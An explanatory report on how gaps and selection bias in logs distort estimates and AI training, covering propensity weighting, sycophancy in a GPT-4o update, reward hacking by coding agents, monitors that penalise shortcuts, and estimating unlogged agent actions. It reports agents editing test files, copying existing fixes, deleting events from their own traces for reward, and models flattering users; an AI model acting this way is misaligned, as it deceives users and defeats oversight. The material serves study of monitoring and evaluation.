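The airline wants to know how many customers would accept if it offered everyone a voucher. *Counterfactual Estimation and Optimization of Click Metrics for Search Engines* (2014) answers questions of this kind with the inverse propensity estimate. For n logged decisions, the estimated value of action a is

(1/n) × Σᵢ 1[aᵢ = a] × rᵢ ÷ pᵢ

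where 1[aᵢ = a] equals 1 if the software took action a in decision i and 0 if it didn't, rᵢ is the reward, and pᵢ is the propensity.

Say that the software chose B in 50 of 1,000 decisions, always with a propensity of 0.05, and that ten customers accepted. Each acceptance stands for 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20 customers, much as each trace in a 1% sample stands for 100 runs. The estimate is

(10 ÷ 0.05) ÷ 1,000 = 0.2

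A simple average gives the same answer, 10 out of 50, because the propensity never varied. But perhaps half of the 1,000 customers are business travellers, who get a voucher with probability 0.08, and half are families, who get one with probability 0.02. The software again offers 50 vouchers, 40 to business travellers and 10 to families. Ten customers accept, of whom 4 are business travellers and 6 are families. The simple average is still 0.2, but the estimate becomes

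(4 ÷ 0.08 + 6 ÷ 0.02) ÷ 1,000 = 0.35

The higher figure, 0.35, is the better estimate because the software had mostly offered vouchers to business travellers, only 10% of whom wanted one, compared with 60% of the families. An analyst who has the counts but not the propensities can't tell whether the answer is 0.2 or 0.35. The analyst can reconstruct the propensities from the counts in each group if the log shows who was travelling on business, but not if the software relied on a field that nobody logged.

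Uneven propensities also make the estimate less certain. *Combining Offline Causal Inference and Online Bandit Learning for Data Driven Decision* (2020) gives a formula for the effective number of observations:

(Σ 1/pᵢ)² ÷ Σ (1/pᵢ²) = 1,000² ÷ 31,250 = 32

The 50 vouchers therefore carry about as much information as 32 vouchers with equal propensities. Far more information is lost when an agent takes many steps, because the propensity of a whole run is the product of the probabilities of its steps. If an agent takes 50 steps, each with a probability of 0.8, the run's propensity is about 1 in 70,000. A single success would count as 70,000 runs, so the estimate would be useless.

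### Actions that the system never tried

If the airline's software has never offered cash, the sum for cash has no terms and the formula gives 0, even if every customer would have taken the money. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (2020) proves more generally that when a new system would take actions that the old one never took, the estimate of its value is too low by the average reward those actions would have earned. If a new system offered cash to 30% of customers and 90% of them accepted, its estimated value would be 0.27 too low. An airline that chose its offers by these estimates would still not offer cash, so its log would continue to have no data about it.

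According to *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support* (2021), existing data alone generally can't remove a large bias of this kind. *Effective Evaluation using Logged Bandit Feedback from Multiple Loggers* (2017) points to a simple precaution, giving every action at least a small probability while the system is in use. This costs little when the actions are offering vouchers, but even a 1% probability is too high for an action as harmful as a coding agent deleting a customer database.

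Many systems always show the option with the highest score, without any randomness. *Inverse Propensity Score based offline estimator for deterministic ranking lists using position bias* (2022) replaces the missing propensities with a model of how likely people are to look at each position in a list. In two experiments with industrial data, the estimates correlated strongly with results from live use but had a fairly constant bias. The method uses an assumption about people's behaviour in place of a logged value, and it works only if that assumption is reasonably accurate.

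### Loans that nobody granted

A bank finds out whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan. This is the selective labels problem, in which an earlier decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe. (A label is the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict.)

Suppose 500 people with low incomes apply for a loan. Loan officers interview them and lend to the 100 who explain most convincingly how they will repay, and 95 of those do. The log contains each borrower's income and repayments but nothing about the interview. A model trained on this log will learn that 95% of low-income borrowers repay. If the bank then replaces its officers with the model and lends to all 500, and only half of the other 400 repay, the repayment rate will be 59% (295 out of 500).

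The error can also hurt applicants. If the officers turned down everyone from a certain district, the log has no repayments from that district. A developer who treats rejections as defaults will then train the model to turn down the district's applicants too.

A larger log doesn't solve the problem, because a million more loans chosen by the same officers would have the same bias. If the lender approved a random 40 of the 400 rejected applicants, it would soon learn that about half of them don't repay, at a cost of about 20 bad loans. For an AI agent, a dangerous command that an engineer refuses is like a rejected applicant. The log doesn't record what the command would have done, and a model trained on approved commands learns only from those that engineers already trusted.

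### What a thumbs-up records

A chatbot's reply is also an action, and developers can use the user's rating of it as a reward. The April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts, behaviour known as sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company missed this before release.

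OpenAI trains its models by reinforcement learning. The model writes several replies, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In OpenAI's early assessment, this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The assessment doesn't separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

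A thumbs-up records that a user liked a reply, usually before the user has acted on it or seen the result. OpenAI admitted in its first statement, which *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

The tests before release had a similar gap. OpenAI gave the new version to a small group of users and compared their ratings, preferences between replies and usage with those for the old version. The results looked good, but these measures overlap with the signal OpenAI had just added to training, so a model that had learned to please people would do well on both. OpenAI's other tests of the model's behaviour also looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy.

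Some of OpenAI's expert testers noticed that the model "felt" slightly off, although they were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI chose the favourable numbers over their impressions and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision. The rollout finished on a Friday, by Sunday the problem was clear, and on Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version.

### Ratings of conversations that mislead

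Anthropic later published evidence that the problem is wider than one update. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI classifiers to look for conversations that might distort a user's picture of reality, for instance because Claude agreed that the user was the target of a conspiracy. They also looked for conversations in which users might let Claude make their moral judgements or decide how they acted in personal matters.

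Severe cases of possible reality distortion made up fewer than one in 1,000 of the 1.5 million conversations in the main sample. In a second analysis, of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025, those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

Among users who had apparently already come to harm, the share of thumbs-up ratings was still above average for those who had adopted false beliefs, but well below average for those who had sent a message that Claude drafted and then regretted it. A rating can reflect harm that the user has noticed, but people who believe something false don't know it's false, so the developer can't learn of this harm from their ratings.

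Sharma and colleagues point out that each rating applies to a whole conversation, and that nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. The raters also chose to take part. The researchers had to use rated conversations to study changes over time, because Anthropic keeps them longer than ordinary ones. Risky cases appeared to become more common in them during 2025, which could reflect a real increase or a change in who was rating.

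Instead of using raw ratings directly, developers often train a preference model to predict how well people will like a reply, and use its score as the reward. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts that invited harmful answers, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 replies to each, and used the preference model to select among them. The selected replies were about as good as the average reply. In this test, general training in honesty had offset the preference model's bias towards flattery but had not made it favour replies without flattery.

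Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, considers it risky to include thumbs-up data in training at all. But feedback can be useful if users can check the work. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026), by the developers of Alibaba's Qwen models, analysed how senior software engineers responded to a coding assistant. After the opening requests, 20.0% of their messages expressed disapproval, 3.5% expressed approval and the rest were neutral. Engineers complain when code doesn't work and otherwise move on to the next request. Training on this feedback improved the model on five internal tests, by up to 13.3 percentage points. A user whom Claude has convinced of a conspiracy can't test the claim the way these engineers could test code by running it.

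### Agents that learn only from successful runs

A common way to train an agent is to have a strong model attempt many tasks, discard the runs that fail, and train a weaker model to imitate the rest. This gives the training data the same survivorship bias as Wald's sample of returning bombers. *Marathoner* (2026), a recent example, trained a model on 40,820 runs, every one of which had passed all the tests for its task. It had set 53,000 tasks in each of three agent programs, so if each program made one attempt per task, it kept about a quarter of the runs.

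Tasks that no run solves can drop out of training. Many reinforcement learning methods score each attempt against the average of a group of attempts at the same task. If all of them fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing. *FailForge* (2026) notes that some methods therefore drop these groups, which removes the hardest tasks from training. Some of these tasks should be removed, however, because they are flawed. *The Verification Horizon* found that tasks nobody solved were much more likely to have unclear instructions or tests that didn't match the instructions.

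Successful runs also contain mistakes. An agent may edit the wrong file, undo the change and eventually fix the bug. The run passes, and *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) points out that a model trained on it will copy the wrong edit and the undo as well as the fix, because the pass applies to the whole run.

In *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (2026), Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues at the software company JetBrains tested what failed runs can add to training. They started with a public dataset of about 25,000 coding runs, 61% of which had failed. The usual method would discard all the failures. They took 5,000 successful and 5,000 failed runs, trained the same model on different combinations, and measured how many problems it then solved on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs.

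Before this training, the model solved 7.0% of the problems. Training on the successful runs alone raised this to 30.9%. Adding the failed runs without marking the mistakes reduced it to 28.5%, because the model also learned to imitate the errors. In a third version, another AI model read each failed run and marked the harmful steps. These steps stayed in the run as context, but the model was not trained to produce them. This version solved 32.2% of the problems. The gain of 1.3 points over successes alone is small but statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.4 to 2.3.

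Training on failed runs alone also gave 28.5%, so most of what could be learned from the successful runs was present in the failures too. The marking was crude. Slinko and colleagues judged 444 steps themselves and found that it had caught only 28% of the harmful ones. More careful marking might help more. However, the result fell to 29.4% when they also removed the marked steps from the successful runs, perhaps because some of those steps were useful.

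A failed run can be a correct solution to a different task. An agent that was asked for the cheapest flight and found an expensive one has still shown how to find a flight. *AgentHER* (Ding, 2026) relabels failed runs with the tasks they did accomplish and reports improvements of 7.6% to 11.4% over training on successes alone, across four model families.

### Memories of success and failure

An agent can learn from logs without further training of its underlying model. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) explains that software can store what earlier runs revealed and retrieve it when it becomes relevant again. The agent receives these notes as text.

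Adding failures to such a memory has had mixed results. *ReasoningBank* (2025) draws general lessons from earlier runs. On shopping tasks in WebArena, a benchmark of imitation websites, its success rate was 46.5% with lessons from successes only and 49.7% with lessons from failures included. An older method, Agent Workflow Memory, turns successful runs into step-by-step instructions. Adding failed runs lowered its success rate from 44.4% to 42.2%, perhaps because instructions based on a failed run can lead to the same failure.

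*Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026) compared lessons from failures with lessons from successes on 720 tasks that required several tools. The agent answered 68.1% correctly without memory, 71.0% with lessons from failures, 72.2% with lessons from successes and 73.2% with both. The differences among the three kinds of memory could be due to chance, but the effects on the agent's behaviour were clearer. It found 81.0% of the tools it needed with lessons from failures and 78.7% with lessons from successes. Lessons from successes helped it finish in 5.4 steps on average instead of 6.3.

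| How the system uses failed runs | Successes only | With failures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training that imitates every step | 30.9% | 28.5% |
| Training that leaves out steps marked as harmful | 30.9% | 32.2% |
| Memory of step-by-step instructions | 44.4% | 42.2% |
| Memory of general lessons, shopping tasks | 46.5% | 49.7% |
| Memory of general lessons, tool tasks | 72.2% | 73.2% |

The percentages can be compared only within a row. In both rows where adding failures hurt, the system treated a failed run as an example to follow. Some of the differences are small. For example, the improvement from 46.5% to 49.7% is about six of WebArena's 187 shopping tasks.

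Lessons from failures carry their own risk, because somebody has to guess why the run failed. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* that a single label of success or failure doesn't show which of many actions was responsible. On two benchmarks, one about crafting objects in Minecraft and the other about science experiments, lessons from failures worked better than lessons from successes, and both together worked best. But of the tasks the agent usually solved without any memory, it failed 9.3% on one benchmark and 9.4% on the other when given only lessons from failures.

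Part of that is ordinary variation. Across all eight test sets, an agent that repeated the tasks without memory failed 9.7% of those it usually solved. Still, the two rates fell to 7.1% and 8.9% when the agent could check a lesson against the original trace of the run it came from. In one case, a lesson wrongly ruled out a valid crafting method, and the agent corrected it after reading the trace of a run in which the method had worked. If a company keeps only the lessons, its agent can't make this correction.

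A memory meant to hold only successful runs may also hold failed ones. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (Hajimiri, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues, 2026) examines the workflows that AWM stored after an AI judge had marked the runs as successful. On shopping tasks, about half of the workflows came from runs that had failed, compared with 11% to 19% on tasks from a discussion site. The judge read the agent's own text and sometimes saw the final page, but it never saw the pages in between, so it couldn't tell whether the agent had looked up the price it reported.

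*ReasoningBank* reports that its results hardly changed when the judge's accuracy varied between 70% and 90%. *Hippo* (2026) found that feedback quality mattered more. Replacing a more detailed judge with bare success-or-failure labels lowered success rates by 1.8% to 8.5%, depending on the website.

Hajimiri and colleagues also question whether these memories are worth the computation they require. They gave an agent without memory the same amount of computation and let it take more steps instead. With Gemini 3 Flash, this agent solved 44.8% of the WebArena tasks, compared with 39.3% to 41.0% for three memory methods. The tasks in the study were mostly self-contained, so memory could be more useful to an agent that deals with the same customers for months.

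Failed actions worth keeping for later study can still hinder an agent during a run. *The Cost of Failure* (2026) found that agents succeed less often when their context contains earlier errors. Hard tasks could partly explain this, since they cause more errors and task failures. But when the researchers rewarded a small model for avoiding failed actions as well as for completing the task, its success rate on a set of simulated household tasks rose from 31.2% to 41.2%.

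### How a pass teaches a shortcut

Training for coding agents usually scores each task with automatic tests. The agent gets a reward of 1 if its corrected program passes and 0 otherwise. Because the reward depends only on the outcome, it is the same whether the agent found the bug or copied the published fix from the internet. If copying succeeds more often than debugging, training will make copying more common.

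Coding agents often took shortcuts in the runs behind *LEGO-RL* (2026), a system for training them. Before its developers added defences, agents read the project's version history, which can contain the solution, in 4.6% to 20.5% of runs and edited the test files in 2.4% to 19.4%. In another 2.5% of cases, the grading software applied the correct solution, so the agent could get a reward for doing nothing.

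*The Verification Horizon* describes training runs on tasks in which the Qwen Team had already closed some of the known loopholes. The agent passed the tests in 60.0% of all runs, but in 72.3% of those in which it had taken the shortcut of looking for an existing solution. It did this in only 4.3% of runs, but a reward based on passing would favour them.

The team then logged the agent's steps as well as its result, including every command it ran, network connection it made and file it opened or edited. A monitor searched these logs for shortcuts, and training penalised the runs it flagged. The table shows the averages on three benchmarks.

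| Result of the run | Training without the monitor | Training with the monitor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Passed, no shortcut flagged | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed with a flagged shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| All passes | 68.8% | 61.1% |

All three rows together show that the agent had become much better at solving the tasks honestly. A developer who had only the last row would conclude that the monitor had made the agent worse.

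However, "no shortcut flagged" depends on the same monitor that supplied the penalties. An agent that found a shortcut that wasn't on the monitor's list would count as honest, and training would reward it. The Qwen Team therefore had another AI system review samples of runs after each training stage and added any new shortcuts to the list. That reduces the problem, but the review concentrated on runs that had passed or that the monitor had already flagged.

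The same thing can happen without cheating. When the team trained a model to build web pages, judges that looked at the source code and screenshots gave higher scores to longer code, so the model's code kept getting longer. A judge that clicked through the finished page in a browser didn't have this effect.

### Five rounds of training on logged failures

Gaps in a log can matter more over time even if the log keeps recording the same kinds of failure. Suppose a company's agent fails 120 times per 10,000 runs. The log captures 100 of these failures, such as crashes, and misses 20, such as confident wrong answers that nobody reports. Each round of training on the logged failures halves their number, but the number of unlogged failures stays at 20.

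| Training rounds | Logged failures | Unlogged failures | All failures | Unlogged share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | 20 | 120 | 17% |
| 1 | 50 | 20 | 70 | 29% |
| 2 | 25 | 20 | 45 | 44% |
| 5 | 3 | 20 | 23 | 87% |

After five rounds, measured failures have fallen by 97% and real failures by 81%, so the training was worthwhile. But a sixth round would halve the measured failures again while reducing the real ones by only about 7%. The company would still measure steady progress, though real progress had mostly stopped. A user who meets a failure now will probably get a wrong answer that looks right, whereas at the start it would probably have been a crash.

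The example assumes that training on logged failures leaves unlogged ones unchanged, but those could also decline if they have the same causes. If each round also removed 20% of the unlogged failures, about 7 would remain after five rounds, and real failures would have fallen by 92%. There is good evidence that lessons can spread to new tasks. In experiments by Lee and colleagues, memories from 50 crafting tasks raised the success rate from 56% to 81% on objects that had not appeared in those tasks. But the new tasks were of the same kind, and the same tests could detect a failure in both. It is harder to show that training on crashes makes an agent's answers more truthful.

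Training can also turn logged failures into unlogged ones. If this happened to one in ten of the failures that disappear from the log, unlogged failures would rise from 20 to about 30. The total number of failures would then fall by 73%, although the measured fall would still be 97%. The GPT-4o update shows that users' approval, which was recorded, can improve while something that nobody was measuring gets worse. Anthropic has a similar concern about rewarding or penalising a model for its written reasoning, because the model could learn to leave the evidence out.

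Bad habits can spread between tasks as well. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) trained models on coding tasks that allowed cheating, then tested them on other tasks that they could pass only by cheating. Training some of the models to have a good character beforehand did not prevent the cheating. If an unlogged shortcut earns rewards in one part of training, the developer can't assume that it will stay there.

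Which effect is stronger depends on what the training changes. If an airline's agent sends double refunds because of faulty retry code, correcting the code prevents both the kind the accounts department found and the kind it missed. But if the agent wrongly refuses refunds, the log might record a failure only when a customer complains. Training the agent to cause fewer complaints could then teach it the refund policy or teach it to refuse more persuasively, and complaints would fall either way.

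## Estimating what is missing and deciding what to record

A company that trains its agent on logged failures can't count the failures the log missed, but it can often estimate how many there were if it has something to compare the log with.

### Overlapping lists

Suppose one list contains 120 incidents and another contains 80, with 30 on both. If the second list picked up incidents regardless of whether the first had them, its 80 incidents are a fair test of the first list. The first list contains 30 of those 80, or 37.5%, so it probably contains about 37.5% of all incidents. That implies a total of

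120 ÷ 0.375 = 120 × 80 ÷ 30 = 320

Together the lists hold 170 different incidents (120 + 80 − 30), so about 150 are on neither. This method is called capture-recapture because biologists use it to count animals. They mark and release the animals they catch, then check how many in the next catch have marks.

The calculation assumes that the lists are independent, and lists that share news sources are not. Suppose 1,000 incidents happened and newspapers covered 320 of them. If both lists choose at random from those 320, we expect an overlap of 120 × 80 ÷ 320 = 30, and the estimate is again 320. This is a good estimate of how many incidents the newspapers covered, but it leaves out the other 680. Two lists drawn independently from all 1,000 incidents would share only about ten.

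Mengesha and colleagues think the sources of the AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor probably overlap substantially, which would lower an estimate based on the two. Other problems raise it. The two databases define incidents slightly differently, and both sometimes combine several events in one entry, so matches are hard to recognise. If a researcher spotted only 20 of the 30 shared incidents, the estimate would rise from 320 to 480. Differences in scope have the same effect. In May 2024 the AIAAIC collection had 905 entries and the AI Incident Database had 657, according to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025). But AIAAIC also accepts "controversies", some of which the other database would reject.

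The estimate is also too low if some failures are much easier to notice than others. Suppose there are 100 conspicuous failures and 1,000 quiet ones, and each list independently records 80% of the conspicuous failures and 10% of the quiet ones. Each list then has 180 failures, and 74 of them appear on both. The estimate is 180 × 180 ÷ 74, or about 438, although 1,100 failures occurred. Separate calculations for the two groups would give the right answers, 100 and 1,000.

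Analysts therefore divide the cases into groups where they can. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) groups fatal incidents by features such as period or region, notes which reporting systems recorded each one, and estimates how many incidents and deaths went unrecorded.

Epidemiologists have used overlapping lists for decades to estimate missing cases. *Estimating Prevalence of Post-war Health Disorders Using Capture-recapture Data* (2022) estimates rates of ALS, a fatal nerve disease, among American military personnel at the time of the 1991 Gulf War. The recorded rates were 0.57 cases a year per 100,000 people for those deployed to the Gulf and 0.38 for the rest. Adjusting for missing cases raised the rates to 0.76 and 0.44. The records had missed a larger share of cases among the deployed, so they understated the difference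 between the groups. The adjustment is uncertain, since six estimation methods gave totals ranging from 40 to 53 deployed cases.

### Counting the actions that agents' logs missed

In *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, Theodoro (2026) applied the method to AI agents. The main experiment replayed recorded agent sessions in runs of about two minutes, each with 316 to 353 actions that changed something or sent data out. Three records covered these actions: the agents' own traces, the access logs of the servers that received the requests, and the final state of the system, including outgoing messages. For 15 to 45 seconds of each run, Theodoro shut down the software that delivered the first two records. A separate ledger kept the true count of actions.

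On average, 6.8% of the actions were in none of the three records. The estimate treated the traces and access logs as one list and the final state as the other. It was typically off by about four actions, whereas counting the actions that appeared in at least one record fell short by about 22. The 95% interval contained the true count in 269 of 277 runs. Theodoro had excluded another 23 runs for technical faults, mostly because the laptop running the experiment had gone to sleep or was low on battery. If all 23 count as failures, the result is 269 of 300, which is too close to the study's 90% target to show that the method met it.

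The final state was essential. With only the traces and access logs, the interval contained the true count in 10 of the 277 runs, because the same outage had removed records from both. The final state also omits actions that later ones overwrote or undid, but an outage doesn't cause those gaps.

Theodoro also simulated various kinds of record loss to find out when the estimate fails.

| Simulated problem | Intervals that contained the true count |
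| --- | --- |
| None: records lost one at a time and matched exactly | 95% |
| Most actions ran in batches, and no log listed the individual steps | 76% |
| The logs lost 12 consecutive actions together | 56% |
| Records matched by what the action did, without an identifier | 40% |
| The logs lost 20% more of the actions that the final state didn't show | 19% |

In the last case the interval was hardly wider than usual, so an auditor would have had no warning. Theodoro concludes that auditors have to review the system's design, because they can't judge the estimate by looking at it. They need to find out which routes an action can take, which component writes each log, and what the logs could lose together. A wider interval fixed the problem with consecutive losses in most of the simulations, and the main experiment used one.

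This is good evidence that the method can work, but it comes from one experimental set-up in which nobody was trying to hide anything. Theodoro also chose the tasks so that about two fifths of the actions would not show in the final state. In another project that Theodoro cites, researchers used overlapping AI judges to estimate the number of wrong labels in a dataset. Their intervals were valid but too wide to be more useful than a simple count.

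### Planted test cases

An operator can estimate a monitor's recall by planting a known number of failures in the logs. Suppose the airline adds 200 traces with double refunds, and the monitor flags 150 of them. Its estimated recall is 75%, with a 95% interval of about 69% to 80%. If the monitor also flagged 300 real double refunds, there were probably about 400 real ones in total (300 ÷ 0.75). If the airline had planted only 20 traces and the monitor had flagged 15, the interval would be much wider, from 53% to 89%.

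Airports use this method to test X-ray operators. The scanner software inserts images of fictitious weapons into scans of real bags and records whether the operator reacts. Zhang, Li and colleagues applied the method to AI when they introduced ten kinds of fault into multi-agent systems. The models that searched the traces almost never recognised a forged guardrail approval, which shows why recall should be measured separately for each type of failure.

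The method fails if the planted cases are easier to find than the real ones. For example, a monitor might catch 90% of obvious failures and 20% of subtle ones. If every planted case is obvious, its recall will appear to be 90%. If there are 1,000 real failures and half are subtle, the monitor will find 550. The operator will estimate a total of 611 (550 ÷ 0.9) and think the monitor missed 61 failures, when it missed 450. People can only plant the kinds of failure they have thought of, so this error is hard to avoid entirely.

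It also matters where the operator plants the cases. Suppose Anthropic had added fake break-ins to the 141,000 transcripts in its first search. The search might have found all of them and still missed the fourth real incident, which was in transcripts it didn't cover. A staged failure tests more of the process. The airline could have a test agent send a duplicate refund to a dummy account, then check whether the payment appeared in the log, whether the monitor flagged it, and whether staff counted it as an incident.

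### A random sample of ordinary runs

Planted cases don't show how many failures of an unexpected kind there are. People may find some of these by closely reading a random sample of runs. The sample has to include runs that the monitor did not flag, because those contain the failures it missed.

Suppose a monitor flags 10,000 of a million runs. Reviewers read 500 of the flagged runs and find 100 real failures, which implies about 2,000 among all the flagged runs. They also read 2,000 of the 990,000 unflagged runs and find four failures, which implies another 1,980. The monitor's recall is therefore about 50%.

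That estimate is rough because it depends on four cases. The 95% interval for the number of unflagged failures runs from about 540 to 5,070, so recall could be from 28% to 79%. A larger sample would narrow the interval, but if a reviewer needs a day for each long trace, these 2,500 traces would already take one person more than ten years. An operator could have an AI model summarise the traces first, but that model might miss the same failures as the monitor.

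The best-known example comes from hospitals. HHS OIG's reviewers looked for harm in a sample of patients instead of starting from incident reports, and found that hospitals had missed about half of it. In AI, Slinko and colleagues checked their automatic marker of harmful steps in a similar way.

Close reading works only if the reader can recognise a failure from the trace. A reviewer will miss a double refund if the payment service repeated the request but the agent's trace shows only one request. The airline needs the payment service's ledger to find those cases.

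### Records that other people hold

If the ledger shows 1,000 double refunds and the agent's log shows 400 of them, the log has a recall of 40% for this type of failure. This comparison is valid only if the ledger is complete or its gaps are unrelated to the gaps in the log. If the ledger is also incomplete, the airline can estimate the total from the overlap between the two records.

In the investigation of the collision near Washington, radar data showed far more close encounters than people had reported. Researchers found OpenAI's agents on other websites partly through those sites' own records. American regulators compare carmakers' crash reports with police reports and news stories.

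Outside records are less useful when nobody reads them, as with the break-ins by Anthropic's models. They also don't exist for a failure that stays inside one company.

Allmendinger and colleagues can't tell whether an incident missing from a company's filings to investors cost the company nothing or had a cost it didn't disclose. Their comparison of incidents with filings also omits companies that don't file with the American securities regulator. One of these, OpenAI, is linked to more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet, Google's parent.

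### What a record costs

All of these methods work better with more records, but records have costs, of which storage is often the smallest. The median trace in the study by Zhang, Li and colleagues is 108,000 tokens, or roughly 430 kilobytes. Ten million traces of that size a month would take up about 4.3 terabytes. At an assumed price of two cents per gigabyte a month, keeping six months of them would cost about $500 a month. Screenshots, backups and fast search would raise the bill considerably, but paying people to read the records would still cost far more.

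Wang and colleagues conclude from their review that even detailed logs may not contain enough evidence to answer a particular question.

Logging can also harm the people whose data are recorded. A refund conversation may mention an illness or a death in the family, and anyone who steals the log can read it. A full trace may reveal a company's trade secrets, such as its system prompt. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that an attacker could cause an incident at a company with a duty to report, just to get confidential information into the report. They also warn that companies may report less if they fear exposing their intellectual property.

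Full traces create the same legal exposure as near-miss reports, although they may also show that the company did nothing wrong. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) allows the AI Office to inspect the premises of the companies it supervises, copy their records and order them to retain data. A company that routinely deletes its logs after 30 days may have little left to hand over by the time it receives such an order.

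### Logging duties in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act sets minimum logging requirements for high-risk AI systems. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and must support monitoring once it is in use. Article 19 requires providers, the companies that develop the systems or sell them under their own names, to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law says otherwise. Article 26 requires the same of deployers.

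These duties start on December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 even if their design does not change. An airline's refund agent is probably not high-risk, so the airline could continue to keep no logs of it.

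Article 12 specifies log fields only for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. These logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. Requiring only the inputs that led to a match protects passers-by, whose faces the operator doesn't have to store. But a log with only these fields can't show how often the system failed to recognise someone it was looking for.

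Keeping logs for six months would have covered most of the detection delays in Anthropic's recent cases, including the 72 days before it discovered the false police tip. It would not have covered the first five of the eleven months in which the classifiers were off, and records of the January break-in that staff found in August might also have been gone. Pustozerova and colleagues likewise argue that six months can be too short to catch attackers who plant false information in an agent's memory little by little.

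By contrast, another EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), limits what organisations can record. Its principle of data minimisation lets them collect only the personal data they need for a stated purpose, and they may not keep it longer than necessary. The AI Act doesn't override these limits. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, the six-month minimum does not apply where EU or national law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Because the AI Act doesn't specify most of the fields to log, a deployer must decide whether it needs the full text of every conversation or could trace a failure with less.

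*EU AI Act* (Fazlioglu, 2026) finds points of tension and even inconsistency between the AI Act and the GDPR, and explains that the AI Act regulates product safety while the GDPR protects a fundamental right. In January 2026 the EU's data protection bodies, the EDPB and EDPS, said joint guidelines with the Commission would appear later that year. In June the privacy association IAPP still expected a first draft "soon".

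Most medium-sized companies have retention policies, according to IAPP, but they often can't prove that these policies cover their AI systems or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs.

### Remedies with evidence behind them

The easiest improvement is to record denominators, such as a daily count of runs by model version, tool and type of task. These counts take almost no space and usually contain no personal data. The evidence for recording them is strong, though it comes from other fields. Wald needed a denominator to make his estimates, and the shuttle engineers misread the risk because their plot didn't include one.

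Keeping full traces of unusual runs and a random sample of the rest also has a solid basis, in sampling theory. The unusual runs provide examples to investigate, and the random sample lets the operator estimate how many failures the definition of "unusual" missed. This approach fits data minimisation fairly well because the operator can delete most ordinary conversations, but it works poorly for rare failures.

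An alarm can warn the operator when expected records stop arriving. If a monitor normally produces λ flags a day, independently of one another, the chance of no flags in t days is

e^(−λt)

Claude Sonnet 5 later marked 1,197 transcripts as high-risk from the eleven months when Anthropic's classifiers were off, or about 3.6 a day. If working classifiers had flagged the same transcripts at a steady rate, the chance of a day without flags would have been 3%, and the chance of two in a row less than 0.1%. Red-teaming probably comes in bursts, so an alarm based on missing flags would have needed longer than two days, but not eleven months. If a monitor rarely flags anything, the operator can send it a planted test case every day and raise the alarm if no flag appears.

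Numbering every action also helps, because a missing number shows that a record is missing. In Theodoro's simulations where records disappeared one at a time, the interval estimated from these numbers contained the true count 94% of the time. That fell to 0.2% when 5% of the actions bypassed the software that assigned the numbers. A gap therefore reliably shows that a record is missing, but an unbroken sequence doesn't prove that the log is complete. The last records of a run can also vanish without leaving a gap.

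Experiments cited by Theodoro give direct evidence that logs need storage the recorded system can't alter. Agents deleted events from their own traces when asked to, and also without being asked when this raised their reward. One defence is a hash chain, in which each entry contains a short code calculated from the entry before it. If anyone changes an old entry, the later codes no longer match. But the chain can't reveal an action that was never logged.

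Permanent storage also conflicts with the duty to delete personal data. An operator can store the conversations separately and put only their codes in the chain. It can then delete a conversation and still prove that the other entries are unchanged. Pustozerova and colleagues regard storing less while keeping the records resistant to tampering as an open research problem.

### Remedies that are still proposals

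Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs longer when an agent does riskier work, such as making purchases, helping with financial decisions or viewing material about weapons. Developers would keep all other logs for a standard period and extend it if an investigation began. The long delays in finding failures support this approach, but it depends on predicting which uses are risky, and few people would have rated the run that produced the false murder tip as high-risk.

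Ezell and colleagues also propose redacted logs for incident reports. Redaction can remove details that analysts later need, as it did in NASA's older aviation reports. An AI trace is harder to redact because the personal details may be the evidence. If the airline blacked out every booking number, an investigator couldn't tell a double refund from two refunds for different passengers. Replacing each number with its own code, used throughout the log, would solve this, but someone with the airline's booking records might still be able to identify the passenger.

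For published reports, Pustozerova and colleagues prefer fixed categories to narrative text, with each category broad enough to contain several incidents. This would protect companies and customers better than redaction. It would also remove the narrative, which is the part of a report most likely to explain an unfamiliar failure, because such a failure doesn't have a category yet. Neither group has tested how often an investigator could still find the cause of a failure from these reduced records.
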